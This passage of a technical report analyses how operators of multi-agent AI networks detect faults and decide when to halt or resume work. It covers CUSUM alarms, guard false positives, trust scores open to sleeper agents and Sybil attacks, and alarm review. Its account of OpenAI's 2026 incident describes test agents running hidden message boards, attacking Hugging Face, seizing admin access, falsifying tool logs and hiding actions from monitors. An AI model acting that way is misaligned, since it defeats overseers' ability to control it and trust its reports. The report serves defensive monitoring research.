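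A better rule can't avoid the trade-off between false alarms and delay. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed fixing the average time between false alarms and then minimising the worst-case delay, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard. That result assumes that the operator knows the distributions before and after the fault, which is unrealistic for a new kind of fault. The standard theory also treats the steps as independent, so a single outage lasting several steps would count as several pieces of evidence, as it would with beta scores.

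Limiting false halts to about 1% of 100-step runs requires a γ of around 10,000. With D = 0.5, the threshold is 9.2 and the alarm comes about 18 steps after the fault. If the operator can tolerate one false alarm per 100 steps, the delay falls to about 9 steps.

Better evidence shortens the delay without adding false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which tries to detect when a language model starts making things up, estimates a D of about 3.5 per token from 33 signals. With evidence that strong, the delay would be fewer than three steps even at a γ of 10,000.

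### Delay in a growing cascade

In a cascade, damage multiplies while CUSUM's running total climbs, and CUSUM's delay formula doesn't account for that growth. The estimate below does, but it is original to this report and untested. It combines CUSUM's delay with the growth factor g from Xie and colleagues' contagion model, counting each CUSUM step as one round of the model.

Raising the threshold by 1 delays the alarm by 1/D steps. If the cascade grows by a factor of g per step, and enough unaffected agents remain for it to keep growing, it will be g^(1/D) times as large when the alarm goes off. With D = 0.5, that is 1.2² = 1.44 times as large for a cascade that grows by 20% each step, and 2² = 4 times as large for one that doubles each step.

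More generally, making false alarms k times rarer raises the threshold by ln k and makes the cascade k^(ln g ÷ D) times larger. For D = 0.5:

| Growth per step | False alarms 2.7 times rarer | 10 times rarer | 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1.2 | Cascade 1.44 times larger | 2.3 times | 5.4 times |
| g = 2 | Cascade 4 times larger | 24 times | 592 times |

If a cascade is slow, an operator can remove 90% of the false alarms by waiting, and the cascade will end up only a little over twice the size. When g is above about 1.65, waiting increases the cascade's size by a larger factor than it reduces false alarms. Waiting might still be worthwhile, since false alarms are so much more common than cascades, but the case for it is far weaker.

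The largest figures in the table won't occur in a small network. With a delay of 9 steps, a doubling cascade could reach 512 agents, so it would take over any office's network long before the alarm, whichever threshold the operator chose. A cascade with g = 1.2 would reach only about five agents in the same time. CUSUM is therefore useful against slow cascades, but fast ones require checking each message before delivery.

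Such checks also limit how much a cascade grows while a circuit breaker waits for more evidence. In Xie and colleagues' AutoGen mesh, claim checking lowered g from 1.68 to 1.15. With D = 0.5, making false alarms ten times rarer would then make the cascade 1.9 times as large, rather than 11 times.

The estimate is probably too pessimistic about later steps. As more agents repeat a wrong date, a detector that watches all of them gains evidence faster, so D rises with the size of the cascade. The estimate also treats damage as proportional to the number of affected agents, although a single email to the client may cause most of the harm.

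### False positive rates in three studies

Published false positive rates run from 0% to 100%, partly because studies count different things. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) counts individual actions. The system it describes checks every action an agent proposes before a separate program carries it out. It applies fixed rules first, then pattern matching and a trained classifier, then a language model that sees only the proposed action, and finally human review. Fokou fed it 280 harmful actions and 50 legitimate ones directly, as if an attacker fully controlled the agent.

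In its default configuration, Parallax blocked 277 of the 280 harmful actions and none of the 50 legitimate ones. In the maximum-security configuration, it blocked every harmful action but also 18 legitimate ones (36%). The main difference is that the default configuration skips the classifier for seven types of action, including sending emails and writing files, and passes them to the language model instead.

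The stricter configuration is hard to justify unless attacks are common or disastrous. It caught about an additional 1% of the harmful actions but blocked an additional 36% of the legitimate ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, this is worthwhile only when a harmful action does more damage than about 34,000 needless blocks. Adjusting the classifier's threshold wouldn't have helped, because it classified the 14 legitimate actions it wrongly blocked as harmful with complete confidence. Its training examples were malicious instructions, which look different from the contents of an ordinary email or file.

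The 0% rate in the default configuration is uncertain. The language model caused the other four wrongly blocked actions, which Fokou attributes to variation between runs because these commands go through the same checks in both configurations. Repeating the default test might therefore block some of them. Zero out of 50 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% per action, and even a 1% rate would interrupt most runs of 100 actions if errors were independent. Fokou also revised the rules after early tests exposed gaps, so new attacks would probably succeed more often than 3 times in 280.

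In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) count alarms by whole run. They wrote five general rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on the order of events. One rule forbids deleting anything without earlier approval. They used an existing program to check recorded runs against the rules. For GPT-4o's runs in AgentDojo, the program flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%).

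An alarm from these rules multiplies the odds of harm by only about 2.4, so a 0.1% probability of harm would rise to about 0.24%. Kekatos and colleagues consider the false-alarm rate too high for automatic blocking and suggest using the rules to select runs for human review.

The rate is high largely because AgentDojo gives the agent one instruction and no chance to ask for approval. A rule that requires approval therefore fires on every risky action, even a legitimate one. In the banking tasks, where agents often have to move money, 79% of benign runs set off an alarm. In 52.5% of runs in τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer conversations, users gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. The same rules should therefore raise fewer false alarms in an office that asks for approvals and records them.

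More specific rules also did better. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule against unapproved transfers with one that fired only if the payee had never appeared in the account's earlier data. False alarms in benign banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, and detection fell from 79% to 70%. But an attacker who planted a single line that made the payee look familiar could reverse the verdict in 94% of the runs the new rule had flagged. This trick stopped working when the rule accepted a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent had made, and detection and false alarms did not change.

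*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied commit guards, which check just before an agent writes to a database whether anything has changed since the agent read it. Suppose the scheduling agent sees that a room is free and plans to book it. Before it does, a colleague either books the room or adds a note about the projector. Only the first change makes the agent's booking wrong.

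Zheng and colleagues simulated both kinds of change for 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role. With no guard, 45.5% of all writes were unsafe. Each of the three guards below prevented every unsafe write in the main test, but they differed greatly in how often they blocked an action after a harmless change:

| The guard blocks the write if | Blocked after a harmless change | Attempts that ended safely and successfully |
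|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29% |
| The record the agent read has changed | 80% | 38% |
| A condition the action depends on no longer holds | 0% | 74% |

These are shares of harmless changes, and the guards blocked nothing when nothing had changed. The false positive rate per attempt therefore depends on how busy the database is and what the other programs are doing. In a test with 16 programs changing records at once, the second guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were.

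The third guard avoids the usual trade-off because it uses better information, like a detector with a higher D. But somebody has to write down every condition that matters. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that their conditions did not cover, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The third guard let all five through, while the second stopped three. This is an argument for the cautious side of the dispute, since a crude rule that blocks too much can stop faults that nobody thought of.

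### Tests that would settle the dispute

The most urgent measurement is the false positive rate per run during ordinary work, which is still missing for both claim checking and Airlock. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of healthy runs trigger a halt, an operator needs about 300 independent healthy runs with no alarms. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent benign cases for setting the threshold. Even if none of them raised a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 12%, so Gao's alarm policy abstained, and Gao did not count its 0% false alarm rate as a success. The operator should also set the threshold before the test, using runs that the detector wasn't trained on.

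To estimate how often runs are harmful, staff need to check a random sample of all runs, including those that raised no alarm. If they review only flagged runs, they never learn what the detector missed. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three harmful runs, enough for a rough estimate.

A randomised trial could measure C, the harm done by a false alarm. The operator would deliberately halt a small random share of healthy, non-urgent runs and compare them with the rest, counting late work, repeated work and failures in other agents that were waiting. The operator could later plant a few harmless test faults to see whether staff who had seen many false alarms responded more slowly. The results would replace Axelsson's extrapolation from power stations with evidence from agent networks.

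To measure L, researchers could plant the same fault in many copies of a network and halt each copy after a randomly chosen number of steps. The difference in damage between copies halted at step 5 and copies halted at step 20 is the damage caused by waiting the extra 15 steps. Researchers could use the same data to estimate the growth factor g and test whether cascades become k^(ln g ÷ D) times larger when false alarms become k times rarer.

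A direct comparison could test three policies on the same runs: halting at the first alarm, halting when CUSUM reaches its threshold, and never halting automatically. Researchers could include many harmful runs, as long as they weighted the results to match how often such runs really occur. Parallax's test had more than five attacks for every legitimate action, so its unweighted results are a poor guide to a normal working day. Halting at the first alarm would beat never halting if L ÷ C exceeded the number of needless halts per justified one, which was 22 in the example. It would beat CUSUM only if acting sooner prevented more damage than the extra needless halts caused. The best policy could well differ between client emails and invoices, so the comparison should report each kind of work separately.

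## Whether a good record predicts the next action

An operator who can't investigate every alarm might use each agent's record to decide which alarms to take seriously. In the office with 10,000 runs, an alarm multiplied the odds of harm by 45. If, judging by their records, a careless agent causes harm in 1 run in 50 and a reliable one in 1 run in 10,000, the chance of harm after an alarm is 48% for the careless agent and about 0.4% for the reliable one. Ignoring alarms about the reliable agent would then save a lot of work, but this relies on past conduct predicting future conduct. If it doesn't, an attacker could earn a good record and then cause harm while the operator ignores the alarms.

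Defenders of trust scores argue that agents behave consistently enough for past conduct to help predict future conduct. An agent runs on the same model with the same instructions every day, and a compromised agent usually stays compromised until somebody repairs it. Their best evidence is that DynaTrust blocked fewer attacks without its trust record.

Critics reply that scores encourage manipulation and fail when conditions change. They base much of their case on online marketplaces. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) describe three threats in these marketplaces: members who escape a bad reputation by opening a new account, careless or dishonest feedback, and fake identities.

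### Good conduct before an attack

The simplest manipulation is to behave well until the score is high enough and then defect. Under the beta score, eight good jobs take a new agent from 0.5 to 0.9. If a score of 0.9 were enough for access to the client list, an agent could get it with only eight correct calendar entries.

A sleeper agent and an honest agent with identical records get identical scores, so no rule based only on past outcomes can prevent the sleeper's first attack. The record helps only against later attacks, as it did with the sleeper in DynaTrust's case study. Trust scores therefore work much better against small, repeated faults than against a single disastrous one.

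An operator can limit the damage by capping what an agent may do on the strength of its record alone, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment above $500, however high the agent's score. The drawback is that honest agents with excellent records have to wait for approval too.

### Fresh identities

Under the beta score, any agent that has fallen below 0.5 could raise its score by registering again under a new name. This is a serious problem in an open market, where another company's agent can return unrecognized. It is rarely a problem in an office where the operator creates every agent, although DynaTrust does something similar when it gives an isolated agent's replica a clean record.

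Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much honest members lose because of this. In their model, members meet in random pairs each round, and each cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. A share α of members leaves after each round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

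If names are permanent, members can punish a defector in the next round, so everyone cooperates and the average payoff is 1. If new names are free, a member can defect, gain 1 extra, and return as a newcomer. To make this unprofitable, established members have to treat newcomers badly. In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established members, who sometimes defect in return. Each such defection costs the newcomer 2, so when few members leave each round, defecting about half the time is enough to cancel the gain from a new name. The average payoff per round falls to

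1 − α ÷ (2 − α)

which is 0.95 if a tenth of the members leave each round and 0.89 if a fifth do.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where members occasionally defect by mistake, no equilibrium does noticeably better than distrusting all newcomers. Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected would spare them little, because in a large network somebody defects by mistake in almost every round.

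An agent network might limit newcomers to low-risk jobs, require human approval for their actions or give them little influence on joint decisions. EigenTrust goes further and gives newcomers no trust unless they are pre-trusted. An honest agent from a small firm may then never get enough work to build a record. The average payoff understates this harm, because established members gain part of what newcomers lose.

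The model also assumes that members care about their future payoffs. Hoffman and colleagues explain in a survey of reputation systems that reputation is supposed to deter dishonesty as well as help people choose whom to trust. But an attacker who hijacks somebody else's agent loses nothing when the agent's score collapses, so the score can't deter the attack and can only help with prediction.

Charging for each new name is an alternative to mistreating newcomers, but it works badly when some members are much richer than others. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, members expect to gain at most 10 over their lifetime, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. The fee would have to exceed 100 to deter a rich member from defecting for a gain of 1, but no poor member would pay that much to gain 10. Traupman mentions CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out programs,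 as another hurdle for new accounts, but they don't suit a network of AI agents, where honest members are programs too.

Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that each person can obtain only once per network. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and signs the new identifier without seeing it, so it knows who has registered but not under which name. Members can then safely trust newcomers who hold such an identifier, but everyone has to rely on the intermediary not to register anyone twice. Because a company can create any number of agents, the identifier would have to belong to the company, and one faulty agent could damage the reputation of all the company's other agents.

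### Many identities under one owner

In 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur described the Sybil attack, in which one owner runs many identities that appear to be independent. The fake identities can outvote honest agents or rate each other highly.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied whether a scoring rule can resist a Sybil attack, in which an attacker splits itself into several identities. They assume a fixed network of ratings. The attacker can divide the ratings it has received among its identities and invent ratings between them. A scoring rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and gives no agent a special role. They prove that no symmetric rule can rule out a profitable Sybil attack, except useless rules such as giving everyone the same score. Loiseau (2016) adds in the lecture slides *Network Economics* that this holds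 even if the attacker can create only one extra identity.

An attacker with unlimited identities can copy the whole network, creating a fake counterpart for every agent and the same ratings between them. A symmetric rule gives each counterpart the same score as the original, so the top agent's counterpart gets the top agent's score.

Resistant rules therefore measure trust from the viewpoint of a particular agent. One such rule treats ratings as pipe capacities and scores each agent by the largest flow of trust that can reach it from a trusted starting point. Suppose an office's agents have given a supplier's agent ratings that add up to 3. The supplier then creates 100 more identities, which all rate each other at 1,000. At most 3 units can flow into the group, so none of the identities can score above 3.

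But each of them can score 3, because the rule calculates their scores separately. If the office offers a job to every agent that scores above 2, the supplier gets 101 jobs instead of one. For this reason, the test in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) adds up the scores of all the attacker's identities, and the maximum-flow rule fails it.

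Stannat and colleagues say that an attacker can't improve its rank under this rule either, but Loiseau says that it can, and a small example supports Loiseau. Suppose the office gives a travel agent a rating of 2 and a booking agent a rating of 1, and the travel agent rates the booking agent at 2. The booking agent scores 1 + 2 = 3 and the travel agent scores 2. The travel agent then splits into two identities, one that keeps the office's rating and another that rates the booking agent. The office's rating of the travel agent no longer counts toward the booking agent's score, which falls to 1, below the travel agent's 2. Loiseau lists another rule, PathRank, that prevents both kinds of gain, but it uses only the shortest path of ratings to each agent and so ignores most of the evidence.

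All these rules favour agents already connected to the starting point, directly or through others, and an honest newcomer without such a connection gets nothing. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) propose in *MeritRank* to tolerate some Sybils and limit what they gain, because a decentralised system has to trade off resisting them against its other aims.

Christiano (2016) criticizes many reputation systems for relying on secret algorithms, low stakes or outside information to prevent manipulation. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* instead presents a protocol which guarantees that each user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user, so the loss per interaction shrinks over time. This helps an agent that makes thousands of small bookings, but it doesn't rule out a serious loss early on, such as a leaked client list.

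### Mutual praise and false complaints

Agents can also manipulate scores with dishonest ratings. Five false complaints from a rival lower an agent's beta score as much as five real failures. People may also withhold justified complaints. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative feedback when it was warranted, because users were apparently holding back for fear of retaliation.

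Paying raters for agreeing with each other makes this worse. In an example from Loiseau, half of all products are good and half are poor. A rater has a good experience with 85% of the good ones and 45% of the poor ones. After a rater has a bad experience, there is still a 54% chance that the next rater will have a good one, so a rater paid for agreement would do better to lie and report a good experience.

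Peer prediction corrects this. It converts each rater's report into a probability for what another rater will report, then scores the first rater by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the other's actual report. If the other rater is honest, a rater with a bad experience scores −0.69 on average for reporting it and −0.76 for lying, so honesty is the better strategy. But two raters who always report a good experience score −0.34 each, well above the honest average of −0.63. Loiseau considers such an outcome less likely, which may be true of strangers but not of agents that share an owner.

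An operator can instead require evidence for each complaint, such as the client's original email. This stops most false complaints but also discards true ones that nobody can prove. Alternatively, the operator can have an outside model do the scoring, as in A-Trust.

### DART's trial with three malicious agents

DART, published in September 2026, combines a long record with a short one. It assigns more work to agents with suitable skills, a good reputation and spare capacity. After each task, Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, calculate an anomaly score

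B = 0.30 · (1 − s) + 0.25 · (1 − q) + 0.25 · (1 − V) + 0.10 · (1 − M) + 0.10 · D

Here s is 1 if the task ran successfully and 0 if it failed, and q is a quality rating from GPT-4o. V is the result of a separate check, such as a software test or a comparison with a known answer. M measures how well the agent's skills match the task, and D measures how far the agent overran the deadline. Every term lies between 0 and 1.

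The average of B over the agent's last five tasks is Ψ. The system permanently isolates an agent when Ψ reaches 0.65. It also updates a long-run reputation ρ, which it keeps between 0 and 1:

ρ ← η · ρ + (1 − η) · (P − κ · Ω − μ · Ψ)

P is the agent's performance on the latest task, and Ω is the share of all its past tasks that failed. η sets how slowly the reputation changes, and κ and μ set the size of the penalties. The long-run reputation affects how much work an agent gets, but whether the agent is isolated depends only on Ψ. An agent with a thousand good tasks therefore gets no more leniency than one with five, which is partly consistent with the critics' point.

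The trial simulated 150 rounds with 19 honest agents and 3 malicious ones, which began to corrupt their outputs in round 30.

| Malicious agent | Outputs corrupted | Rounds from first attack to isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 100% | 2 |
| Alpha | 70% | 11 |
| Gamma | 60% | 20 |

DART isolated no honest agents and kept 99.3% of corrupted outputs out of later work. Attackers lasted longer when they mixed in more legitimate work.

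The absence of false flags is limited evidence, because zero out of 19 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15% of honest agents. The honest agents also hardly ever failed in this trial, so few failures could have triggered a false flag. The network completed 100% of tasks before the attack and 99.8% after the last isolation, compared with 93% in an earlier test with the same 19 agents. An honest agent with a full window needs at least four failures in its last five tasks to reach the threshold, which is very unlikely unless the failures share a cause. A calendar outage could cause such failures, and the agent would then be isolated permanently.

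In a separate simulation, a threshold of 0.35 shortened the delay to 7.3 rounds but wrongly isolated 13.2% of agents. Thresholds of 0.55 or more wrongly isolated none, but the delay rose to as much as 15.7 rounds. Extending the window from 3 tasks to 20 raised the delay from 6.1 rounds to 48.

The trial is also a poor test of defection after good conduct. Kumal and colleagues delayed the attack so that the malicious agents could establish trust, but when the attack began, Beta's reputation was 0.50, the value every agent starts with.

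An attacker who knows the threshold could probably avoid isolation. With Gamma's skill rating, even a completely useless and very late output scores only about 0.91. If an agent with that rating corrupts exactly three of every five outputs in a regular pattern, Ψ never exceeds about 0.56. Gamma corrupted the same share and was caught, presumably because its bad outputs happened to cluster. Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the threshold.

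DART would also miss the scheduling agent. A wrong date returns no error, so s is 1. If the entry scores 0.9 for both quality and skill match, arrives on time and fails verification completely, B is 0.025 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.285. Even if the agent got every date wrong and the checker caught every mistake, Ψ would not come near 0.65.

Checking individual outputs seems to have provided most of the protection in the trial, since it blocked corrupted outputs before DART had isolated any agents. The evidence that long-run reputation helps is weak. In the earlier test, adding reputation to skill matching raised the success rate from 89.1% to 90.4%, but with five runs and standard deviations of about two points, the difference could easily be due to chance. The full system's gain, to 93.3%, is more convincing, but that system also included workload balancing, incentives and anomaly detection.

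### Records that stop being relevant

A record can mislead even if nobody manipulates it. Suppose an agent has 196 good outcomes and 4 bad ones when its operator switches it to a new model that gets only 70% of jobs right. After 20 more jobs, 14 of them good, a beta score that weights old and new jobs equally is still 0.95. Counting only the jobs since the switch gives 0.68.

Resetting the score after every update would fix this, but it would also discard a proven agent's record each time. A compromise is to keep a fraction of the old counts. If the operator keeps 5%, the agent's score starts at 0.90 after the switch and falls to about 0.78 after the 20 jobs. The right fraction depends on how much the update changed the agent's behavior, which the operator may not know. A new tool or a reworded instruction can affect behavior as much as a new model.

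A record from easy tasks is similarly misleading about hard ones. An agent that has booked 100 internal meetings without a mistake scores 0.99, but that score is weak evidence that it can arrange a client visit across three time zones. A single score can also rank agents in the wrong order. If one agent gets 95% of easy jobs right and another gets 80% of hard ones, the second may be better for a hard job despite its lower score.

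An operator can keep a separate score for each kind of task, but each score then rests on less evidence. An agent with 90 good outcomes in 100 jobs has a beta score of 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If those jobs are split evenly among ten kinds of task, a kind with 9 good outcomes in 10 has a score of 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.10. DART's trial avoided this problem by using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, but an office can't choose the mix of its work.

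Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes and then confirm each other's work. If three agents read an ambiguous email as "Thursday" and a fourth correctly reads it as "Tuesday", a system that rewards agreement raises the first three agents' scores and lowers the fourth's.

Shared errors also weaken juries. If five jurors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 0.9% of cases. If half of each juror's errors instead come from a blind spot they all share, the majority is wrong in 5.1% of cases. Adding jurors with the same blind spot can't push this below 5%, because they are all wrong in the same 5% of cases.

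Choosing jurors built on different models should help if the blind spot comes from the model, though some of those models may be weaker or more expensive. It won't help if the jurors all read the same faulty information, like the corrupted booking in Airlock's meeting-room tests, so they need separate evidence as well as separate models.

### Testing prediction over a long deployment

A convincing test would run for months in a working network and record an agent's trust score before each of its actions. Auditors who can't see the scores would then check a random sample of actions. The researchers could grade the predictions with the Brier score, which Loiseau explains using weather forecasts. A prediction that an action will be good with probability p scores 1 − (1 − p)² if the action is good and 1 − p² if it is bad, so honest probabilities score highest on average.

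Auditors should compare a forecast based on the agent's record with one based only on the type of task. Suppose 95% of all actions are good, but half the agents get 99% right and the other half 91%. Perfect knowledge of each agent's reliability would raise the average Brier score only from 0.9525 to 0.9541. Auditors would need to check about 900 independent actions to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain, and more if the records reflect reliability imperfectly.

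The test should also change the conditions that critics worry about. The operator could replace models and introduce harder tasks on randomly chosen dates, then measure how long the scores remain misleading. In a simulated copy of the network, hired attackers could learn the scoring rule and try to do as much damage as possible before they are isolated. Some would have to keep one identity, while others could create new ones freely. The difference in damage between the two groups would show how much the protection depends on permanent identities, and the treatment of honest newcomers would show the protection's drawbacks.

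The defenders would be right to let a good record outweigh a weak alarm if scores improved the forecasts even shortly after a change and informed attackers did little damage. If the improvement disappeared after each model update, or if attackers could easily earn trust and do serious damage with one action, operators should use records only to assign routine work and check every high-risk action, whichever agent proposes it.

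## Who stops the work, and when it may resume

Checking high-risk actions helps only if a person or program can stop an action that fails the check. Supporters of automatic stops argue that only software is fast enough. In Airlock's smart-home test, the next wrong command came within seconds of the alarm, before anyone could have investigated. Supporters of human review reply that software misreads context. If the scheduling agent moves 40 meetings in a minute, it may have malfunctioned, or a client may have cancelled a conference, and a limit on calendar changes trips in both cases. But a person who could tell the difference may be asleep or have many other alarms to read.

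### The alarms at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. An OpenAI team had already seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the test and found that agents were using a shared package store as a message board, according to OpenAI's technical report. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents continued until their traffic crashed the store on 4 July.

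Over the next two days, staff took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and switched to a fresh copy, which also erased the messages. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. The new runs began at about 21:00 that day, and agents were communicating again within 20 hours, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

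Another alarm went off at OpenAI at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but found another version still running on 29 July.

### An alarm needs someone able to act on it

The June alarm was correct, and the people who investigated it found the message board, so a better detector alone would not have stopped the run. The investigators needed the authority to halt it and enough information to see why they should. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July response did not see the board's significance, although another team had seen similar activity in May.

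Context may even have misled the on-call staff. An agent probing a network would look alarming in an office but fairly normal in a test of hacking skills. This is a guess, since OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. But it points to a weakness in the case for human review, because people who know the context can also use it to explain away a real alarm.

Under OpenAI's new rules, monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alarms page someone at any hour. The paged teams are expected to pause the work unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers, and plans to specify who may pause work and who approves restarting it. Under these rules, the June run should have stopped, because the responders had confirmed the activity.

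A notification within half an hour would probably have been fast enough in July. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, so the number had doubled about every 31 minutes. During a 30-minute wait for the notification and another 30 minutes for a decision, the group would have nearly quadrupled, but the attack on Hugging Face was still more than two days away. The same delay would be too slow to stop a wrong lamp command or a ticket purchase that was seconds away.

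OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but detecting an incident that is already known is an easy test. An earlier page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the run.

### How many alarms people can review

A 30-minute limit works only if a reviewer is free. Suppose a network raises 200 alarms a day and each takes six minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes 20 hours. If 4% of the alarms are real, as in the earlier example of a network with rare faults, more than 19 of those hours go to false alarms.

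One reviewer on duty around the clock could just manage this, which takes about four people working five eight-hour shifts a week. But alarms don't arrive at even intervals. Let λ be the number of alarms per hour and μ the number a reviewer can handle per hour. If alarms arrive at random and review times vary in the way that standard queueing theory assumes, the average wait before a single reviewer opens an alarm is

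wait = (λ ÷ μ) ÷ (μ − λ)

Here λ is 8.33 and μ is 10, so the average wait is half an hour. The table adds the corresponding result for two reviewers:

| Alarms per day | Reviewers on duty | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 30 minutes |
| 220 | 1 | 66 minutes |
| 200 | 2 | 1.3 minutes |

With one reviewer, a 10% rise in alarms more than doubles the wait, and at 240 alarms a day the backlog grows without limit. A cascade is worse because its alarms arrive together. If 50 agents repeat the Thursday error and each sets off an alarm, one person needs five hours to review them all. An operator with a provenance graph could group the alarms by origin and review them as one case.

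Six minutes is also optimistic for agents that run for days. For METR's investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most many millions of tokens long. They delegated much of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. These agents also often took on the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and Sol was one of the models involved in the attack, so its judgement was hardly independent. Yet METR thinks it couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without AI help, and an office with thousands of long runs would face the same choice.

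### While an alarm waits

An operator can combine the two approaches by having software hold a risky action immediately and a person decide whether to release it. How often this is worthwhile depends on how long actions wait for review. Suppose holding a harmless client email does 2 units of harm per hour, and holding a harmful one prevents 9 units. With one reviewer, the average hold lasts 36 minutes including the review, so holding a harmless email does 1.2 units of harm. By the rule used earlier for restricting permissions, the hold is worthwhile if the probability that the email is harmful exceeds 1.2 ÷ 10.2, or 12%. With two reviewers, the hold lasts about 7 minutes and the threshold falls to 2.6%. An alarm that is right 4% of the time therefore justifies a hold with two reviewers but not with one.

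Better human review thus makes automatic holds more useful, but the software has to act before the email is sent. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes an OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents that reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, too late to prevent anything the agent did during the interaction.

If nobody reviews the alarm in time, the safest default depends on the action. A payment to an unknown account should stay on hold, while a draft that no other agent will read can continue. If delay would be harmful, the system should send the alarm to a second reviewer.

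### When the detector itself fails

A crashed detector raises no alarms, so the network appears to have no faults. The detector should therefore send a regular signal that it is running, and the operator should plant harmless test faults to check that it still flags them. OpenAI is adding automated probes that test its controls regularly.

When the detector's signal stops, the agents can continue unwatched (failing open) or halt (failing closed). A detector that works 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. Failing closed would halt the network for all of those hours and let anyone able to crash the detector stop the work, while failing open would give the same attacker a period without supervision. A compromise is to let agents read and draft while payments, outgoing emails and permission changes wait for a backup check.

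A detector can also keep running but miss what it is meant to catch. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. METR found that agents had falsified some records of their tool use in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A regular signal would not reveal this kind of failure, so an operator also needs outsiders who try to evade the detector.

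### A restart needs the cause removed

The July clean-up removed the message board, but the new agents had the same habits and the same motive to look for help as the agents that built it. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced unauthorised communication in the model that drove the attack. The test also still contained tasks that looked impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

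Every common way of restarting work can leave a cause in place:

| Method | What can be lost | What can be repeated | How the fault can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial traffic | Time, while other jobs wait | Real actions taken during a failed trial | The trial jobs don't trigger it |
| Restoring a checkpoint | Good work done since the checkpoint | Model calls and outside actions | The checkpoint already contains it |
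| Replacing the agent | Memory of unfinished work | Jobs the new agent doesn't know are finished | The model, instructions or shared files still carry it |
| Returning permissions gradually | Work that needs the missing permissions | Jobs that people did by hand in the meantime | It appears only once the agent regains a powerful permission |

A software breaker in its half-open state lets through trial traffic, which works well after an outage because a failed call is obvious. A wrong date is less obvious, so the operator has to compare the scheduling agent's trial entries with the original emails to find out whether it still makes that mistake. Small trials also miss rare faults. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the restarted test used the main message board. If 5% of agents would use it, a trial with ten agents has a 60% chance of including none of them. The agents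 in such a small trial would also have fewer others to find.

To resume work from a checkpoint, the operator has to know when the fault began. TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, an opinion piece by a software vendor's technology chief, recommends restarting a ten-step job that fails at step nine from that step instead of from step one. This saves money if the fault began at step nine. But if the job picked up a wrong date at step three, every later checkpoint contains it, so the operator has to return to the end of step two. When the agents repeat the later steps, they may buy a second ticket, much as LangGraph repeated outside actions in Zhan and colleagues' tests.

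Replacing an agent with a clean replica, as DynaTrust does, removes a fault only from that agent's memory. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. An operator should therefore clean shared files before starting the replacement.

### Restoring access in stages

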